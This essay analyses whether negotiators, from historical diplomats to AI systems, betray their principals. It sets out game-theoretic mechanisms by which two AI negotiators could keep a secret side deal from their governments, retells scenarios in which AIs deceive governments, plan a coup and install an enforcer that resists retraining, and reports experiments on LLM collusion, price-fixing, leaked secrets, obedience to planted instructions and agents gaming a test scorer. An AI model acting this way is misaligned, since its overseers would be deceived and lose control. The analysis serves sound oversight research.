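The European Commission has negotiated trade agreements for the member states of the European Community, now the European Union, since the 1960s. The Council, made up of national ministers, gives the Commission a mandate and later approves or rejects the result. Meunier's *Divided but United* examines this arrangement in the farm talks between the Community and the United States from 1986 to 1993.

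The talks made no progress for six years. France wanted to protect its farmers' export subsidies, and because the Council in practice decided by unanimity, the Community's offers went no further than the most reluctant government would allow. At a meeting in Brussels in December 1990, the Council's president asked the Commission to show some flexibility. Its agriculture commissioner, Ray MacSharry, tried to do so, but the proposed compromise, a 30 percent cut in farm support and protection, exceeded his mandate, and the meeting collapsed. In May 1992 the Council reformed the Community's farm policy. The reform was vague about export subsidies, which gave the negotiators more room to negotiate.

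By November MacSharry was close to a deal. At talks in Chicago, the Americans wanted to know whether the Council would support it. MacSharry surprised them by bringing in John Gummer, the British minister who chaired the Agriculture Council, to assure them that it would. Gummer had come to Chicago in secret. That evening the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, told MacSharry that the deal exceeded his mandate and that the member states would vote it down. MacSharry resigned but returned within days.

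At a Council meeting on 16 November, France asked whether the proposed agreement was compatible with the reform, and MacSharry did not answer. Two days later, at Blair House in Washington, he offered to cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent. His fellow commissioner Frans Andriessen had heard nothing about the offer in advance, but backed him after hesitating for a few seconds. The two sides completed the agreement by telephone on 20 November.

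Most member states supported the agreement, but France demanded that the Council reopen it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that ministers settled in September 1993 on asking the Americans for "clarification", and that the commissioner for agriculture insisted this was not renegotiation. But Meunier calls it a renegotiation and finds that the final text was more favourable to France. The Council also tightened its control over the Commission's negotiators, who had to report every two weeks and show ministers the final agreement before concluding it. As part of this tightening, the ministers secretly decided to approve the whole trade round by unanimous vote.

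Meunier concludes from this that the Commission has the most freedom when its mandate is vague and governments can outvote one another. It has the least when any single government can veto the result, because the government with the most extreme position then controls the negotiators closely. This is one negotiation observed over several years, so it cannot separate the effect of control from the effects of other changes. For example, the United States threatened a 200 percent tariff on $300 million of European food in the weeks before Blair House. Meunier also acknowledges that domestic politics and trade-offs between sectors influenced the talks.

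Tight control also led to leaks. Hugo Paemen, the Community's chief negotiator, complained that because governments debated their position in the Council and the papers leaked, the other side always knew the least they would accept. A government that sends its negotiator detailed instructions and receives frequent reports creates documents worth stealing. Meunier adds that a visible constraint can help, for the reason Schelling gave, and that in this case the Americans had to offer terms France could accept.

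### How the departures came to light

| Case | Departure | How it became known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erskine, 1809 | Waived three conditions | His own reports | Britain disowned the deal and recalled him |
| Trist, 1848 | Negotiated after his recall | His own letter | The Senate approved; he lost his job and pay |
| Björkö, 1905 | Monarchs signed against official advice | The signed text | Ministers on both sides blocked it |
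| Nitze, 1982 | Proposed a deal outside the zero option | His own report | Both capitals refused; he kept his post |
| Blair House, 1992 | Went beyond the mandate, in France's view | Disputes during the talks | The Community reopened it |

Erskine, Trist and Nitze told their superiors what they had done, and in every case the disputed terms were plain to anyone who read them, so their governments did not need to investigate. These cases therefore do not show how often governments would catch a hidden term, whose effect is not apparent from its wording.

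It is also hard to say how common collusion has been. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven case studies on subjects from nuclear disarmament to human rights and trade. Such cases can show how negotiators on opposite sides help each other, but not how often, because they are not a random sample of negotiations and any collusion that stayed secret could not be included.

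All five departures produced an agreement, or the outline of one, that strict obedience would have prevented. This is partly a selection effect again, because a negotiator who departs from instructions by being too stubborn leaves no treaty for anyone to repudiate. But negotiators may also come to want agreement for its own sake. Perle told Nitze, as an insult, that he was "an inveterate problem solver". An AI system rewarded for getting agreements signed would also want agreement for its own sake.

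### Lawyers and their clients

Lawyers are a better analogy than diplomats for negotiators with a private stake, because lawyers sometimes earn more from a bad settlement and few diplomats earn more by signing a bad treaty.

Suppose two companies are in a dispute and each pays its lawyer $300 an hour. The lawyers each spend another hundred hours demanding documents from the other side, which doesn't change the eventual settlement. Each lawyer has earned $30,000 for work that did nothing for the client who paid for it. As with clause t, both agents gain and both principals lose. The lawyers don't have to discuss it, because every demand gives the other side a respectable reason to respond.

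Collusion in a class action resembles one state bribing the other's negotiator more than it resembles a side deal between negotiators, because the company is a principal and profits from it. Even so, people often describe class actions as the standard example of collusion between agents. One lawyer represents thousands of customers, each with too little at stake to supervise the case. If an honest settlement would pay the customers $8 million and the lawyer $2 million, the company might instead offer the customers $3 million and the lawyer $4 million. The lawyer would gain $2 million, the company would save $3 million and the customers would lose $5 million.

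The remedy in American federal courts is that a judge must approve a class settlement before it binds the class. At the hearing, however, the lawyers on both sides defend the same document, so the judge may hear no criticism of it unless a class member objects. A legislature has the same difficulty when both negotiators recommend a treaty to it.

Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in 1994 that lawyers can also help hostile clients cooperate. Two people who do not trust each other can each hire a lawyer with a reputation for fair dealing. The lawyers protect those reputations because they expect to meet again, and the clients avoid an expensive fight. But lawyers with a strong enough relationship to do this could also protect each other instead of their clients, and a client who sees them getting on well cannot easily tell which is happening.

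### When slack helped the principal

Trist's case is the best historical argument for leaving negotiators some discretion. If he had obeyed, the United States might have gone on fighting for land that its Senate did not insist on having. The farm talks also support this argument. Under close supervision, the Community's negotiators failed to reach a deal for six years. Six months after the 1992 reform loosened their mandate, they had one that most of their principals wanted.

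Around the time of the 1978 Bonn summit, Japanese officials who wanted more public spending used American demands to argue against their own Ministry of Finance. Putnam quotes one official of that ministry who judged the outcome "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while one from the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty. Putnam believes each leader at Bonn thought he was serving his nation's interest. But he also notes that Jimmy Carter may not have fully understood what his promise on oil prices would mean at home, so a leader acting in good faith may still not understand what he is agreeing to.

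Whether Nitze's departure from his instructions would have served the United States well is still unsettled. In March 1983 Reagan offered Moscow an interim agreement that would have left some missiles in place, which was close to Nitze's general approach but not to all its details. Graham thinks Nitze's 1982 formula would have settled the matter at once on very favourable terms. Rowny thinks that giving up the Pershing II would have permanently ruled out a satisfactory treaty. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles, and by the end of the three-year elimination period they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016).

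That result was much better than the one Nitze and Kvitsinsky sketched, which counts in favour of Reagan's refusal. But it came only after the Soviet delegation had walked out and talks had stopped for more than a year. It also depended a good deal on Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, which nobody in Washington could have counted on in 1982, so the outcome doesn't prove that refusing was a sound decision at the time.

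Trist's treaty, Nitze's formula and the Blair House accord were useful departures, and each went to people who could read the terms and reject them before they took effect. With Erskine's promise, ships sailed before his government could review it. A government might reasonably let its negotiator explore ideas that its instructions exclude, so long as it withholds the power to commit the state to them. This would have preserved what was valuable in Nitze's walk, but it would not help if reviewers misread the effect of a term.

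### What carries over to AI negotiators

Erskine faced the same problem as an AI system given a task with an impossible requirement. His instructions demanded something that the other side had no power to grant, and a letter to London and its reply would have taken months, so he had to guess whether his principal cared more about the wording or the purpose. An AI negotiator can ask its ministry in seconds, so it has less excuse for guessing, and a ministry could treat any unreported change to its conditions as a warning sign. But an official who has to answer three hundred questions a day will start approving requests out of habit, and one who refuses everything unfamiliar will cause a deadlock like that of 1990.

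Polk's recall took six weeks to reach Trist, and Canning heard of Erskine's promise a month after the exchange of notes. Instant communication has removed such delays, but AI negotiators could create a new kind. If two of them exchange a thousand drafts in a day and the responsible official can read only ten, the official is as far behind events as Canning was, even though the ministry already has every draft on file.

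Penalties meant for human negotiators transfer poorly to AI systems. Trist knowingly gave up his career and income, perhaps because he cared more about the treaty. Nitze faced no penalty. The law played little part, and Polk apparently knew of no provision for punishing an envoy for departing from his instructions. The threat of losing a salary or going to prison does not deter an AI system, and a penalty works only if it takes away something that the system's choices favour. A state can still prosecute or sue the people who built the system, which would matter if a side deal was made for their private gain.

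Human negotiators are not perfectly loyal, but governments know roughly where their loyalty comes from. Nitze's opponents thought he was wrong about missiles, but Graham does not describe any of them as doubting which country he was working for. Nitze and Kvitsinsky had grown up in rival states, had families and reputations there, and would have to live with the results. An AI negotiator has no such history, so its government can judge its loyalty only from its training and behaviour.

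People in a delegation also have separate careers and separate opinions. After everyone agreed with him at two early meetings, Nitze had his chief of staff telephone each member of the delegation and tell them to challenge his views or leave. A ministry that staffs its delegation with six copies of one model could give them the same order and still get objections that all overlook the same problems.

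A government can test an AI negotiator repeatedly because it can copy the system. A ministry can run a hundred mock negotiations with the same instructions and count how often the system departs from them, which was impossible with a human envoy such as Trist, who ignored his recall from Mexico. However, a system that recognises a rehearsal may behave better in it than in real talks.

The other large difference between human and AI negotiators is the records they leave. Nobody else heard what Nitze and Kvitsinsky said on the felled trees, and in November 1983 the West European governments had to choose between an American and a Soviet account of a private conversation. Two AI systems can leave a complete log, and if each ministry holds its own copy, neither can easily invent an offer by the other's negotiator.

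Diplomats value unrecorded conversations because they can suggest an idea without committing anyone to it. AI negotiators may need such conversations less, since a government can always say that a suggestion was only the machine's. But a government could also let its system make a promise, collect the benefit while the rival acts on it, and then announce that the system had exceeded its instructions. Grey feared that Americans would suspect Britain of such a trick. If a state blamed its AI, its rival would find it even harder to tell whether the system had really malfunctioned.

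## How two negotiators could hold each other to a secret bargain

Erskine, Trist and Nitze all told their governments what they had done. An AI negotiator with a side deal could also disclose it, and might gain from doing so. In the running example, when both systems have a loyalty weight of 0.1, a hidden clause at t = 1 gives each of them 6 more than an honest treaty would. No court will enforce a promise of silence between them, and each has proof of the deal, which its own government would like to see.

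Suppose that if only one negotiator reports the clause, it gains 10 because its government trusts it with more work, and the other loses 4 because its government replaces it. If both report, the governments delete the clause and reward neither. Each cell gives the payoff to X's negotiator first, then the payoff to Y's.

| | Y's negotiator stays silent | Y's negotiator reports |
|---|---|---|
| X's negotiator stays silent | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
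| X's negotiator reports | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

X's negotiator does better by reporting than by staying silent, both when Y's stays silent (10 rather than 6) and when Y's reports (0 rather than −4). The same is true of Y's negotiator, so both report and get nothing, although both would have gained if both had stayed silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually hope the players will find a way to cooperate, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats mutual cooperation as collusion when each of two AI agents is tempted to report the other.

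The dilemma disappears if reporting is worth less than 6. A ministry that shut down both the accuser and the accused as a precaution might make a report worth −2 to the system that made it. Neither system would then want to report a silent partner, and the deal would need no enforcement. (A bounty has the opposite effect, because it raises the 10.)

Besides reporting the bargain, either system can cheat by collecting its own benefit and then breaking any promise it made to do something later, such as support the other in a dispute.

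### Repeated dealings

Two systems that expect to meet again have a reason to keep quiet now. Suppose they negotiate a new treaty every year and can hide a similar clause each time. Both follow a rule game theorists call "grim trigger", which is to stay silent until either one reports, and then to report every time after that.

Let δ be the weight that a negotiator gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. If both always stay silent, each gets 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, or 6/(1 − δ). A negotiator that reports in the first year gets 10 and then nothing, because the collusion ends. Silence is at least as good if 6/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means δ is at least 0.4.

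For other payoffs, let T be the gain from reporting alone, S the gain from shared silence and N the gain when both report. The condition is then

δ ≥ (T − S)/(T − N).

If reporting alone were worth 30 instead of 10, for example, δ would have to be at least 0.8.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance of another meeting. A system that discounts next year's gains by 10 percent needs at least a 44 percent chance of facing the same partner again to keep the bargain. Governments could lower the chance below 44 percent by replacing their negotiators often. But this would not help if the new system kept to the old bargain, as a later version of the same model might.

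Grim trigger also works only if each negotiator finds out when the other reports. X's government might act on a report without revealing where it came from, and send the same negotiator to the next talks to report again. If Y's negotiator discovered this only after the second treaty, the two reports would be worth 10 + 10δ. The negotiators would then stay silent only if δ were at least 0.63.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider repetition a rather brittle basis for cooperation. Repeated games have many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no player can gain by abandoning alone. One is for both systems always to report, so even two very patient systems can keep a secret bargain only if each comes to expect the other's silence. The paper also describes a model of players on a social network in which a gradual change in conditions made everyone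 suddenly stop cooperating.

They add that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. A treaty that settles the rivalry between two states for good might also be the last that their negotiators work on. If both systems know that a treaty is their last, neither has any future collusion to lose by reporting a secret bargain over it. They then have no future collusion to protect when they negotiate the treaty before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier treaty.

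For one-off games, Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest a method borrowed from arms control. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has completed its last step before taking the next. Two negotiators could in principle use this method to give up their ability to break a bargain. It works only if every step can be verified and neither side would do better by stopping at any point. Such a sequence does not always exist, and determining whether one does is computationally hard in general.

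### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs, unlike two people, might be able to look inside each other to see what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) imagines players who each submit a program to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Adapted to the two negotiators, Tennenholtz's program would stay silent if the other program was identical to it and report otherwise.

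If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 6. If one side submits anything else, the texts differ, the original program reports, and the side that changed its program gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. It works even if the two sides meet only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits McAfee with an earlier version, from 1984.

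Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hurt it. That minimum is 0 here, so the bargain could be very lopsided. For example, Y's negotiator might always stay silent while X's reports half the time, which on average gives X's negotiator 8 and Y's 1.

The theory does not transfer easily to disloyal negotiators. It assumes that the people whom the programs serve choose them, and no government would knowingly choose a program that hides a clause from it. The two systems would have to write the programs themselves and then be unable to overrule them. Language models can write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote Python strategies that analysed each other's code and adapted to it. Making the programs binding is harder, because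 a system that can still report the bargain to its ministry has not committed itself to keeping it.

Requiring an exact match is another weakness. The negotiators for X and Y have different instructions, so their full texts would differ even if they ran on the same model. Researchers have therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program will do instead of how it is written. One of them, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that the other program will cooperate with it.

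Two DupocBots can cooperate with each other, although this looks circular because each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both DupocBots cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, provided that the limit is large enough, so both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed this result with a computer proof checker. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that programs can cooperate like this without being copies of each other and without letting an opponent exploit them.

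But a large language model has billions of parameters and no logic as simple as DupocBot's few lines, so simulating one might be easier than proving what it will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about a hundred rounds on average. Each program in the chain then copies that choice. Against such a partner, a negotiator that always reported would average 0.1 instead of 6. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the method can work against programs that are hard to interpret.

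To use it, each negotiator would need a working copy of the other, including its instructions. States have good reason to protect these whether or not they worry about collusion, because if Y's system could simulate X's, it could learn the worst terms that X would accept. Two states that built their negotiators on the same publicly available model would already have part of what they needed to copy each other's, though their instructions and any further training could stay private.

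Partial information may be enough for some collusion. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a signal about which opponent they face. But they prove that if both players can change their behaviour without changing the signal, reading each other's code leaves the stable outcomes of the original game unchanged. In that case, both negotiators in the example would report.

They also simulated eight simple programs, with the more successful ones becoming more common over time. Full cooperation appeared abruptly once the signal removed enough uncertainty about the opponent. Programs that required 50 percent confidence that a partner was suitable needed a signal that removed 14 percent of the uncertainty, if the signal reflected behaviour. Those that required 80 percent confidence needed 48 percent, the level at which all of the populations cooperated, whereas none did at 47 percent.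 If real systems behaved similarly, a small leak of information about a negotiator could greatly increase the risk of collusion.

A negotiator that can recognise when it is being tested could fool its accomplice as well as its own government. Suppose X's negotiator learns about Y's by watching how it behaves in trial situations. If Y's negotiator can tell a trial from the real deal, it can keep to the secret bargain in the trial and report the collusion afterwards.

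### Copies of one model

Two negotiators that run on the same model might both stay silent without reading each other's code. If one is certain that the other will make the same choice, only two outcomes are possible. Either both stay silent and get 6, or both report and get 0, so silence looks better.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends silence, because choosing silence is evidence that the other system is choosing it too. Causal decision theory recommends reporting, because one system's choice does not cause the other's, and reporting is worth 4 more whatever the other does.

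*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidential argument to systems that are similar but not identical. Suppose a negotiator believes that if it switched from silence to reporting, the other would do the same with probability b. Switching is then worth 10(1 − b) on average, which is no more than 6 if b is at least 0.4. The same formula gives the same threshold for δ. In the repeated game, a negotiator that reports loses its future gains, whereas here reporting makes it less confident that the other is staying silent.

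Kundu and colleagues find that, in the prisoner's dilemma they study, a similarity above one half makes cooperation the only equilibrium. But a negotiator that reasons causally will report at any level of similarity. Exact copies are also rare, since they would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, and the instructions of two rival negotiators are bound to differ. Even matching answers to almost every question in a test may be weak evidence that two systems would make the same choice when one could betray the other.

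Real models vary in how they treat this kind of information. Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score before a prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0 percent and always did at 100 percent, but GPT 5.4 mini did not cooperate at any score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when told the scores came from coin tosses or dice. A negotiator like these two might keep quiet about the bargain because of a meaningless score while its partner reported the bargain.

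There is some evidence that AI agents cooperate even when it seems to be against their own interests. Duclaux and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents that worked together in July 2026 to trick a test's scorer. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for the individual agent. It is unclear whether negotiators for two hostile states would do the same.

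### Enforcement inside the treaty

Governments often create institutions to enforce a treaty, and two colluding negotiators could try to use those institutions to enforce their own bargain. Suppose the dispute body in the running example can rule only when both systems agree. Neither system can then collect its benefits and ignore the other, because each needs the other's vote in every case. This does not require the systems to be copies or to know each other's code.

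This requires both legislatures to approve the body and both governments to obey it. If the governments later discover what the clause does, they can abolish the body together. The negotiators also have no protection before ratification, when a report from either of them would stop the body from being created. The bargain would be safer for them if the body could resist the governments as well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, contains the fullest account of how two negotiators might hold each other to a secret bargain. Its writers describe much of it as guesswork. In both endings, the American and Chinese systems agree on Consensus-1 as their shared successor.

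In the first ending, where both systems are misaligned and betray their states, each country replaces its old system with Consensus-1 under international monitoring. Consensus-1 behaves well for a time, but in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two old systems don't need future dealings with each other to enforce their bargain, because their successor carries it out.

In the second ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks for an offer. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that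 seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. In about 2030, a bloodless coup that the systems have planned for years removes the Chinese leadership.

Before the deal, American diplomats warned China that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned and offered to prove it if they could examine the system. The Chinese leaders suspected a trick and refused. They did agree to run tests that Safer-4 had designed, but in their own data centres, where DeepCent-2 had effectively been in charge of security. The tests found nothing wrong.

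The two systems in this ending do not trust each other at all, so they rely on Consensus-1 to enforce both the public treaty and the secret one. Consensus-1 puts upholding the treaties' terms first, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else. Both countries install these chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither gains an advantage by stopping halfway. If one side broke the agreement after replacing 30 percent of its chips, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

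A government could want this design for honest reasons. It would stop a rival from cheating on an arms treaty, because the rival could not reprogram the enforcer. But if the enforcer had the wrong terms, neither government could reprogram it to correct them.

### Could the bargain in the scenario work?

In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the weaker of the two systems could check what it was getting. If the American system is much more capable, it could slip its own goals into their shared successor without the Chinese system noticing. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay less for any car. The weaker system would want a larger share to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse.

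Merging their goals might also be too difficult. A neural network does not store its values in a separate file that can be copied into another system. Gatlen guesses there is a 90 percent chance that the American system would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with near-perfect accuracy. In that time, the human overseers might become suspicious, or someone might build a stronger AI.

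This objection is stronger against the first ending of *AI 2027* than against the second, where Consensus-1 only has to enforce an agreed list of terms, not share anyone's values. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's written rules can also align it to a treaty, but concedes that nobody can do this yet. If that doesn't change, the two systems could not be sure that Consensus-1 would respect their bargain, and neither could the governments.

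The systems might decide that fighting is less risky than a bargain. In Gatlen's illustration, a fight has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving the American system in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving the Chinese one in control. A lottery that deleted the Chinese system with 80 percent probability and the American one with 20 percent would double each one's chance of ending up in control. But the loser would have to accept the result, and no stronger third party could force it to. If each system cares only about gaining control and expects to get nothing when the other cheats, it does better by fighting unless it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will honour the lottery.

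A large advantage also doesn't guarantee that the stronger system can ignore the weaker one. The Chinese system might, for example, persuade its government to threaten American data centres. Gatlen estimates a chance of about 70 percent that the Chinese system would have enough influence to get a deal if negotiating had no drawbacks. Gatlen acknowledges that all of these probabilities are one person's intuitions.

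The plan also depends on people for a long time, because they have to convert chip factories, install new processors and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. In any month, investigators could discover the secret terms or either system could report them. Even if the chance of exposure is only 5 percent a month, it reaches 46 percent over a year. Exposure helps the states much more if it comes early, because Consensus-1 may be too powerful to remove by the time most of the chips are in place.

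The AI Futures Project's later scenario covers this waiting period in more detail. In it, the escaped Agent-4, the Chinese Deep-2 and the loyal American Elara-3 divide up space. At first only Agent-4 and Deep-2 work together. Either would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they remain allies. This mutual dependence is not enough to secure their later deal with Elara-3, which may soon become strong enough to defeat them both.

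The three systems choose Consensus-1 as their enforcer, but the chips for it will take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed connections between the remaining processors. Inspectors from several countries check that nobody is training a new system, and most of them do not know that they are also protecting a bargain between AIs.

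The later scenario also suggests when the stronger side would not fight. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at 10 percent, but they could kill a great many people by trying. Elara-3 would probably win, but it accepts a quarter of space to avoid those deaths. A strong system that did not care about human lives would have less reason to settle, though it might still want to avoid damage to its own hardware.

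The later scenario's author took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent evidence that AIs would choose this kind of enforcer. He did so after trying other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and running into problems with them. He says he does not know whether the similarity reflects something real about such bargains or his own lack of imagination.

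## What experiments show about AI agents' loyalty and collusion

Finding out whether AI systems are inclined to make secret bargains takes experiments, since scenarios can only describe how such bargains might work. Researchers have placed AI agents in games, markets and negotiations where they could collude, leak secrets or ignore instructions. The agents that colluded mostly did so against outsiders, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether agents would betray the parties they work for.

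### Offering a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would accept an unfair advantage shared with one other player. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples from an orchard that stops bearing fruit if nobody cleans a shared river, and they can freeze one another for several turns.

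The researchers offered each model either a private line to another player or a strategic hint that only the pair would see. They told the model that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to name a partner, and the deal took effect only if the partner also accepted. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted offers at least 98 percent of the time. They were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer.

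Claude's refusals also stopped some other models from colluding. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time, so only 3 percent of its alliances took effect. Only 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's did. With the private line, the shares were 30 percent for GPT-4.1 and 23 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's refusals made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which nearly always shared its hints with GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 agreed. A model that refuses protects the others only if the colluders ask it. Two treaty negotiators cannot look for a more willing partner, so one reliable refuser would stop a side deal between them.

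But the refusals depended on the wording. Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers in neutral language that still described the access as private and exclusive but not as unfair. They later tested four newer models in Liar's Bar.

| Model | Private line, called unfair | Private line, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
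| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools described in the same neutral wording at most 37 percent of the time, so the wording did not simply make models agreeable. An explicit warning reduced acceptance, and the larger models among the original twelve accepted no more than 16 percent of the time when the offer itself raised ethical concerns. An AI negotiator seeking a partner for a side deal would have no reason to include such a warning. It could present a clause that sends disputes to two AI systems as a way to save time.

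Zeng and Rudzicz tested only four small open-weight models in full games. When two players in Liar's Bar could message each other privately, the rate at which they challenged claims fell from 98 percent to 31 percent, and their scores rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. Nearly three quarters of their private messages contained promises not to challenge each other. The fall in challenges suggests that they mostly kept these promises, although nothing enforced them. The partners were to play about thirty games together, so each had something to lose by breaking its word.

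Collusion in these games hurt the other players. The models had no principal to betray, only an instruction to survive and score points, which colluding helped them do. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted 14 percent of hints instead of all of them, though it still accepted every private line. The eight open-weight models behaved the same without the instruction. So part of GPT-4.1's apparent dishonesty came from following its instruction. A negotiator that behaves this way might cheat third countries to benefit its own state and still have a high loyalty weight.

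### Fixing prices

Price-fixing is also collusion against outsiders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same good, each trying to maximise its own profit. Each paid a wholesale price of 10. In the textbook version of this market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic classes this behaviour as collusion too, although equal prices alone would not prove it, because fierce competition also leads sellers to charge the same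 price.

The collusion here harms customers. If each agent had worked for a company, the companies would have profited, at least until a competition authority detected the collusion. The same is true of the cartels that Claude models formed in the business simulation Anderson describes. Zeng and Rudzicz also cite experiments by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in which agents acting as sellers coordinated in simulated auctions. These results show that agents can find a shared interest and act on it quickly, with little or no communication. To collude, two treaty negotiators would need the same ability, but they would also have to be willing to harm their own side.

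### Disloyal, indiscreet or outmatched

Suppose X's negotiator gets 40 units when 50 were available. It may have put another goal ahead of the extra 10, accidentally revealed that X would settle for 40, or just bargained badly. The treaty looks the same in all three cases, so a test of loyalty has to distinguish between them.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The models bargained over refunds, medical bills, deposits and similar matters in 1,435 test scenarios. Each model acted for a simulated client who set a limit the model must not go beyond, a range of offers that needed the client's approval, and facts to keep private. The other side was a script with fixed rules for making concessions. Once a model revealed its client's limit, the script offered exactly that and nothing better.

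| Failure | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to terms worse than the client's limit | 1% | 26% |
| Acting without a required approval | 2% | 23% |
| Revealing the client's limit | 2% | 80% |
| Obeying an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5% | 57% |

(The last row counts only negotiations in which the other side planted an instruction.)

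Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Nemotron-3.5-30B, for example, revealed it in 80 percent of negotiations but accepted terms worse than the limit in only 3 percent. Qwen models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters broke the limit most often, at rates of 26 and 13 percent, and no other model exceeded 6 percent. These breaches look more like confusion than disloyalty, since the script offered agents no private reward.

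A leak can hurt an agent's own side as much as a betrayal. A simple rule-following program that Liu wrote for comparison won 70 percent of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the program's limit, it won nothing. Liu acknowledges that this is close to a worst case, because current AI systems often fail to exploit such a leak.

The best model handled 75 percent of scenarios correctly and without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The worst handled 6 percent, and the rule-following program handled 92 percent. At least one breach occurred in 48 percent of the agreements the models reached, so a signed agreement is poor evidence that an agent did its job faithfully.

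Some models also failed to adjust to new instructions. When the client tightened the limit partway through, 13 percent of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Other models obeyed fake official notices in the other side's messages. One notice claimed that a compliance check required the client's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. A state that tricked its rival's negotiator this way would be cheating the rival, but an investigator who saw only that one system had handed secrets to the other could mistake it for collusion.

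Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Software that blocked unapproved commitments eliminated nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not reduce leaks. A written checklist of duties made no significant difference. The wider experiment did not include the leading companies' most capable models, and most of the models tested ran with reasoning mode turned off.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, covered two of those companies' models. They define loyalty as control over information, meaning that an agent should not leak what an opponent could exploit or base its decisions on manipulative claims. To measure leaks, they gave a language model only the conversation and asked it to reconstruct the client's secrets. A separate model scored how much it had recovered, giving more weight to serious secrets. If a client has two secrets, weighted 3 and 1, and the first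 model reconstructs only the more serious one, leakage is 3/4, or 75 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 percent on this measure and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 percent. Three small open-weight models leaked between 37 and 58 percent. In a separate test, the agents read material that included false or manipulative evidence and then had to choose the option that best suited their client. Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 84 percent, and the small models between 52 and 59 percent.

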